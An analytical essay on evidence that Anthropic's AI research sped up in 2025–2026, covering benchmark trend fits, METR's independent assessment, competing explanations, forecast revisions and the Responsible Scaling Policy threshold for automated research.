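### April 2026: one model above the line

Anthropic published its results for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), an early version had been available to its staff since 24 February, and the jump in capabilities was larger than for most earlier releases. The company gave access only to selected partners, largely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities.

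Anthropic compared Claude Mythos Preview with its predecessors using the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The two indices use the same kind of statistical model but different data. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a web page about the method, Anthropic combined Epoch AI's public data with data on about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Few scores connect the two datasets, so AECI scores are not comparable with public ones. Private tests are less likely to leak into training data and let Anthropic score models it never releases, but outsiders cannot check the scores.

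A line fitted to Anthropic's eight frontier models up to Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) rose by 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of it. Anthropic then fitted two lines instead of one, which gave the slope ratios of 1.86 to 4.3.

A single high score can produce such ratios by itself, so they are weaker evidence of faster progress than they look. Suppose the first eight models lie exactly on the old line and Mythos Preview lies 5.8 points above it. We keep the old line up to one of the two latest models, let it bend there, and fit the slope after the bend by least squares.

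| Where the line bends | Models after the bend | New slope, points a year | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2 | 26 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 1 | 48 | 3.6 |

This reconstruction is rough, since the real scores scatter around the line, but it reproduces much of Anthropic's range from a series whose slope is constant until the last model. With the later bend, the new slope depends entirely on Mythos Preview's score and the 61 days between its release and that of Claude Opus 4.6. If Anthropic had published the same score a month later, the ratio would have been about 2.4.

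The surplus of 5.8 points is more informative than the ratio. If scores scatter around a fixed trend with a standard deviation of 2 points, a line fitted to eight evenly spaced models predicts the ninth with a standard error of about 2.5 points. Mythos Preview would then be 2.3 standard errors above the prediction. The p-value is about 0.02 if the analyst knows the scatter in advance, and about 0.06 if the analyst must estimate it from the same eight models. An ordinary draw was therefore unlikely but possible, and it is more plausible given that people were examining this model because it looked exceptional.

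METR's time horizon did not help settle the question. METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 4.8 hours in November. At the public ECI's usual pace, equivalent to about three doublings a year, the horizon should have doubled 1.1 times since then. The central estimate implies 1.7 doublings, but the lower end of the interval implies only 0.8. The comparison also depends on the starting point. METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours in February, and the central estimate is only about 0.1 doublings above that, compared with 0.5 at the usual pace. METR had too few long tasks to measure such a strong model more precisely, and a shortage of hard problems limits the AECI in the same way.

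The score did not show what caused the gains either. Anthropic attributed them to factors other than AI speeding up its research, though it held this view with less confidence than for any earlier model. Its assessment also included a staff survey and examples of work in which the model fell short of Anthropic's scientists and engineers. The dates partly support Anthropic's view, since staff had used the model widely for only six weeks before publication, so it can't have done much of the research that produced it. Earlier models could have helped, however.

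In May, METR (2026) reviewed the risk report Anthropic had published in February and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR objected to the staff survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted from its own research that people answer such questions poorly. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before automating it completely.

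### Successors close to the old trend

Claude Opus 4.7, which came soon after Mythos Preview, scored about 1.0 point above the old AECI line, within the usual scatter. Extending the new, steeper line would have given a much higher prediction. But Opus 4.7 was not a direct successor to Mythos Preview, since the Mythos models belong to a larger family than the Opus models. It also did not enter Anthropic's slope calculation, because it scored below Mythos Preview.

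The result made model size a more plausible explanation for the jump. By the earlier estimate, about 1.9 to 3.6 times the expected computing budget would produce a surplus this large. If Anthropic had moved to a larger model sooner than its trend implied, Mythos Preview would be well above the capability trend and the next Opus model, Opus 4.7, would be near it. An improvement in training methods should have helped both models, unless it came too late for Opus 4.7 or worked only at a large scale.

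Claude Mythos 5 followed in June and reportedly landed on the long-run trend. Claude Fable 5, also from June, was almost exactly on Epoch AI's trend on the public index. Todd had estimated that Mythos Preview would also be on trend on that index, even though it represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index. A forecaster interested only in the best model from any company therefore had no reason in June to raise the slope of their forecast.

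The public index looks different for Anthropic alone, whose best score rose from 126.51 with Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to 149.97 with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, or 13.5 points a year. From there to Claude Fable 5, it rose at 23 points a year, about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic went from 3.1 points behind the leader to 0.8 ahead. The interval around Claude Fable 5's score could move the later rate by about 6 points a year in either direction, so the exact ratio is uncertain. Still, this comparison, which uses only released models and tests that Anthropic does not control, also points to faster progress at the company.

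By August, Anthropic was less sure that AI had played only a small part. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) covers the company's new risk report. In it, Anthropic said that Claude wrote a large majority of the code added to its production systems, and that AI assistance made research significantly faster, but less than twice as fast. Anthropic had lost some confidence in its conclusions because models were saturating the tests it used.

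The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a true factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is statistically meaningless with uncertainty this large, but it determined which side of a published threshold the company appeared to be on.

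### November 2026: METR's assessment

METR had meanwhile begun a much closer investigation. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR to examine internal data and interview staff while the company was preparing to go public. METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment, from mid-August to late October, and held about fifteen interviews. Its staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staff numbers, and records of how employees used AI. They did not ask to try the unreleased models.

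Unreleased models add observations to a short series and allow a better choice of dates. METR could use the day a model became available to most employees, whereas a public release may come weeks later for commercial or safety reasons. For Mythos Preview the gap was six weeks, in which the old trend rises 1.6 points. Using the earlier date for that model alone would therefore raise its surplus from 5.8 to 7.4 points. If every model were dated this way, the surplus would change only to the extent that the delays differed.

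Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress on the AECI since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The rate rose from about 15 points a year to about 29. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had sped up by a factor of about two, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

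The interval excludes a ratio of 1, but its width depends on the noise model. Suppose progress is a random walk whose noise has a standard deviation of 2 points every two months, as in the earlier power calculation. The standard error is then 4.9 points a year for the slope over the last year and 3.9 for the slope over the nineteen months before it. The difference between the slopes, about 14 points a year, is 2.2 times its standard error. That would be significant if METR had fixed October 2025 as the breakpoint in advance, but not if someone had searched for it.

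Adding other developers' models to the AECI reduced the ratio to 1.4. METR suggested this might be because Anthropic's older scores are too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. A third possible reason is that Anthropic had more room to speed up than the industry as a whole, since on the public index it was behind the overall frontier, which was already rising at about 15 points a year before October 2025.

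METR guessed that AI caused most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80 percent, but stressed that this was very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably influenced the initial speed-up in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

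Readers cannot check how METR reached the 80 percent. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep information from other developers. The redacted material includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic gains and details of possible bottlenecks. Much of it had several plausible interpretations even for those who saw it.

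METR's verdict is evidence about the cause, but outsiders have to estimate its likelihood ratio from METR's reliability. Several facts favour a high ratio. METR took no payment, disclosed the redactions and had access that no other outside group is known to have had. It also reported that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the member's work. But METR and Anthropic staff were looking at the same internal data, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between two independent studies would be.

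### A jump, a steeper slope or both

The size-based explanation from the spring predicts a level shift at Mythos Preview, followed by progress at the old rate. That would have added about 21 points in the year to October 2026, with 15 from the old slope and 6 from the jump, but METR's slope implies 29. The jump therefore accounts for less than half of the 14 points beyond what the old slope would have added.

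Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, makes the same point from METR's chart. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He thinks the internal models' scores rule out a step at Mythos Preview with an unchanged rate of progress, which would still be arguable from the public models alone. The most recent internal scores raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9.

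A jump combined with a smaller change in slope is harder to dismiss. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with several alternative trend lines in *dprkay's Shortform*, and a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matched the data quite well. By the same arithmetic, the old slope, the jump and eight months at the steeper rate add up to between 27 and 28 points, close to METR's 29. With noise of 2 points per model, nobody could reliably distinguish this from a single line that bends in October 2025. But the forecasts for the coming year differ, with about 25 points if there was a jump and 29 if the line bent.

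When dprkay left out the Mythos family, the remaining recent models, including the Opus models, rose at almost 35 points a year, faster than the 27 to 29 of the Mythos models. The smaller models cannot keep gaining at that rate for long without overtaking the larger ones. A likely explanation is distillation, in which Anthropic used the Mythos models to help train the Opus ones. If so, some of the Opus models' recent progress is a delayed effect of the same jump, and treating it as separate evidence of a faster trend would count the jump twice.

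Even a steeper slope does not necessarily mean that AI is speeding up its own development. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous author nostalgebraist points out that the acceleration of 2024 was mostly OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed no such acceleration that year, but they had one of about the same size in late 2025, visible even in the public scores. Each company therefore roughly doubled its pace only once, and the cause in both cases may have been large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later.

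This is a serious alternative to the explanation based on AI assistance because it has a precedent. OpenAI's pace doubled when AI agents were too weak to have caused it, so a doubling at Anthropic is not by itself evidence that agents were the cause. A weakness is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, came out in February 2025 and had already brought the company's largest gain over its own previous best. The explanation therefore has to depend on the scale of this training, not its introduction. METR saw figures on reinforcement learning that could bear on the question and still credited most of the current speed-up to AI. One of the researchers it interviewed favoured a non-AI factor, which Anthropic redacted.

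Timing could help separate these causes. A new AI assistant can only improve later models, and only after researchers learn to use it and the next training run finishes. dprkay guesses that the effect on pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, takes three to six months longer to appear than the effect on later stages. Mythos Preview could hardly explain a break in October 2025, because staff first got access to it in late February. Claude Opus 4.5 could not explain it either, because it came out a month after the break. If AI assistance caused the faster trend, it must either have started with weaker models or, as in METR's account, have taken over from whatever caused the initial rise.

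### From a doubled pace to forecasts

METR's report led several forecasters to expect much faster progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argued that if AI had doubled the pace of progress, it must have increased researchers' effective labour far more than twofold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

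Capabilities improve because developers use more computing power and because they find better methods. If better methods normally supply a share s of progress and growth in computing power stays the same, doubling the total requires progress in methods to speed up by a factor of

(1 + s) / s.

This is 3 if methods supply half of progress and 2.5 if they supply two-thirds. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3.

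Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In the simple model she uses, output is proportional to the square root of each. With no extra computing power, working 2 to 3 times as fast therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

The third step accounts for diminishing returns. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra therefore puts the current increase at perhaps tenfold, and finds this reassuringly close to the twelvefold increase that Anthropic's staff report informally.

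Each step magnifies the uncertainty in the first number. If the true acceleration is 1.3 and AI accounts for 80 percent of it, the second step gives only about 2.2 times as much labour, taking s as one half. If the acceleration is 3, it gives almost 18 times as much. METR would not have been surprised by either. The staff reports add little, because METR's objections to Anthropic's earlier survey apply to them too.

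If more capable models speed up research further, progress could keep accelerating, and Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation goes beyond the AECI data, which show one faster year that a straight line at the new slope fits about as well as a curve would. Progress would keep accelerating only if each gain in capability sped up research enough to overcome diminishing returns. METR reported no bottleneck that would clearly prevent this, but Anthropic redacted the analysis.

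Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also moved their forecasts earlier. They are part of the AI Futures Project, known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. They took METR's estimates to mean that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, about five months earlier than in that scenario. Even under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 had been less than 4 percent. All of them now think an AI system able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027.

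The simplest of their several methods extends the recent rate in a straight line and predicts such a system by the end of 2027, even without a self-feeding loop. A more elaborate method keeps only the simulated futures in which the speed-up matches METR's estimates, and gives a median of February 2027. Adding the condition that the speed-up was only 1.2 in May 2026 gives later dates.

Filtering simulations in this way treats METR's estimate as exact. Bayes' rule gives a more cautious result. Suppose the prior probability of a speed-up of at least 1.7 is 4 percent, and METR's findings are five times as probable with such a speed-up as without one. The posterior probability is then 17 percent. For it to reach 50 percent, the findings would have to be 24 times as probable. The surprise may also mean that the model behind the 4 percent was wrong, as Lifland and colleagues concluded. Mowshowitz,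 who had expected a large speed-up, made only minor changes to his forecasts.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts that gains on benchmarks carry over to ordinary research. He compared time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with the length of tasks that models complete inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model in September, extrapolation gives 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's data suggest about 12 minutes and Google's about 9.

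A constant gap would not affect the slope ratio. If real task lengths were always 1/33 of the extrapolated ones, both would double at the same rate. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict, so the gap is widening. This is evidence that the AECI may overstate how quickly models are becoming useful in research, and a self-feeding loop would depend on that usefulness. Naam's analysis includes hardly any data from Anthropic, because the company has not published comparable figures, so it cannot show whether Anthropic's own work sped up.

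### The policy threshold

The estimated ratio also matters for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for assessing and limiting the risks of its models. In April, the policy's threshold for automated research was compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed it, mainly because it attributed the model's gains to something other than AI.

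As Cotra describes it, the version in force since July has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the increase came from AI automating research, and not from faster growth in computing power or other inputs. In a document filed for its share sale in early November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra interprets METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already met it.

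The data cannot settle whether the first condition is met, because 2 is near the middle of METR's interval. Small choices, such as which baseline to use, determine whether the ratio exceeds 2. METR's slope of 29 points a year is 1.9 times its own baseline of about 15, but 2.1 times the 13.6 that Anthropic calculated in April. Revisions to the index between April and October may account for part of the difference between the baselines. Waiting until the ratio is statistically significantly above 2 would delay action for a long time. If the true ratio were 2.5 and its standard error were 0.35, roughly what METR's interval implies, a one-sided test at the 5 percent level would detect that the ratio was above 2 only about 40 percent of the time.

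The second condition is also ambiguous about how much of the doubling AI must cause. If AI caused 80 percent of a doubling, it sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 or 1.8, depending on how one divides the credit. That is below 2, so it would not meet the threshold if AI had to account for the whole doubling. But as Cotra summarises the condition, AI need only be a plausible cause of the acceleration, and METR's estimate would satisfy that.

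METR also looked at whether Anthropic should have reported a crossing sooner. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold at that time. These judgements are compatible because an early warning is supposed to precede the danger. For such a threshold, missing a real acceleration is worse than a false alarm, which is an argument for acting on a probability well below 95 percent.

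### The latest scores and the next models

Anthropic released its newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, on 9 November 2026. It scores 174 on the revised public index, according to Globaia, and Claude Opus 4.5 scores 152. That is a gain of 22 points in just under a year, or 23 points a year, the same rate as between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 in the September data. Both scores could be off by several points, but there is no sign that Anthropic slowed down or sped up again after its summer releases.

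This is some evidence against the idea that Anthropic was merely copying its rivals' methods. A company that is only catching up should slow to the frontier's pace once it reaches the front. Anthropic took the lead in June, and five months later its average rate was still well above the frontier's usual 15 points a year. If it stays in front, the frontier will rise faster too, and forecasters will have to revise their forecasts for the best available model, which they did not need to do in June.

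The next models will provide more evidence. The table shows the AECI gains from late October 2026 that each of four readings predicts. The third assumes that the rate falls steadily from 29 points a year to 15 over twelve months, as it might if developers ran out of room to expand reinforcement learning. The fourth assumes that the rate doubles from 29 over the same period.

| Reading | Gain after six months | Gain after a year |
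|---|---|---|
| One-time jump, old slope | 7.5 | 15 |
| Lasting faster slope | 14.5 | 29 |
| Temporary speed-up | 13 | 22 |
| Self-feeding loop | 17 | 42 |

If noise accumulates as in a random walk, its standard deviation is about 3.5 points after six months and 4.9 after a year. A gain of 8 points by April 2027 would therefore be a reason to doubt the faster slope, but no plausible gain by then could distinguish a lasting faster slope from a loop. The expected gains for the two differ by 13 points after a year, but even then a gain of 42 would be just within the range for a constant slope, because the upper end of METR's interval corresponds to about 43 points a year. Gains that grew from one half-year to the next would be clearer evidence of a loop.

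Results from other companies would help identify the cause. OpenAI also uses AI agents heavily in its research, but it already had its speed-up from reinforcement learning in 2024. If automated research is now the main cause, OpenAI's models should accelerate a second time. If the cause is Anthropic's late adoption of reinforcement learning, OpenAI's models should not accelerate again, and Anthropic's pace should ease once reinforcement learning takes up most of its computing budget.

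Comparing models of similar size would test what remains of the size-based explanation. If Anthropic's next Mythos models use about as much computing power as its trend implies and still gain 29 points a year, the move to a larger model family cannot explain the gain. Harder tests would guard against a measurement artefact, since METR warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. Analysts need the training budgets and the scores on the harder tests, and Anthropic has so far published neither.
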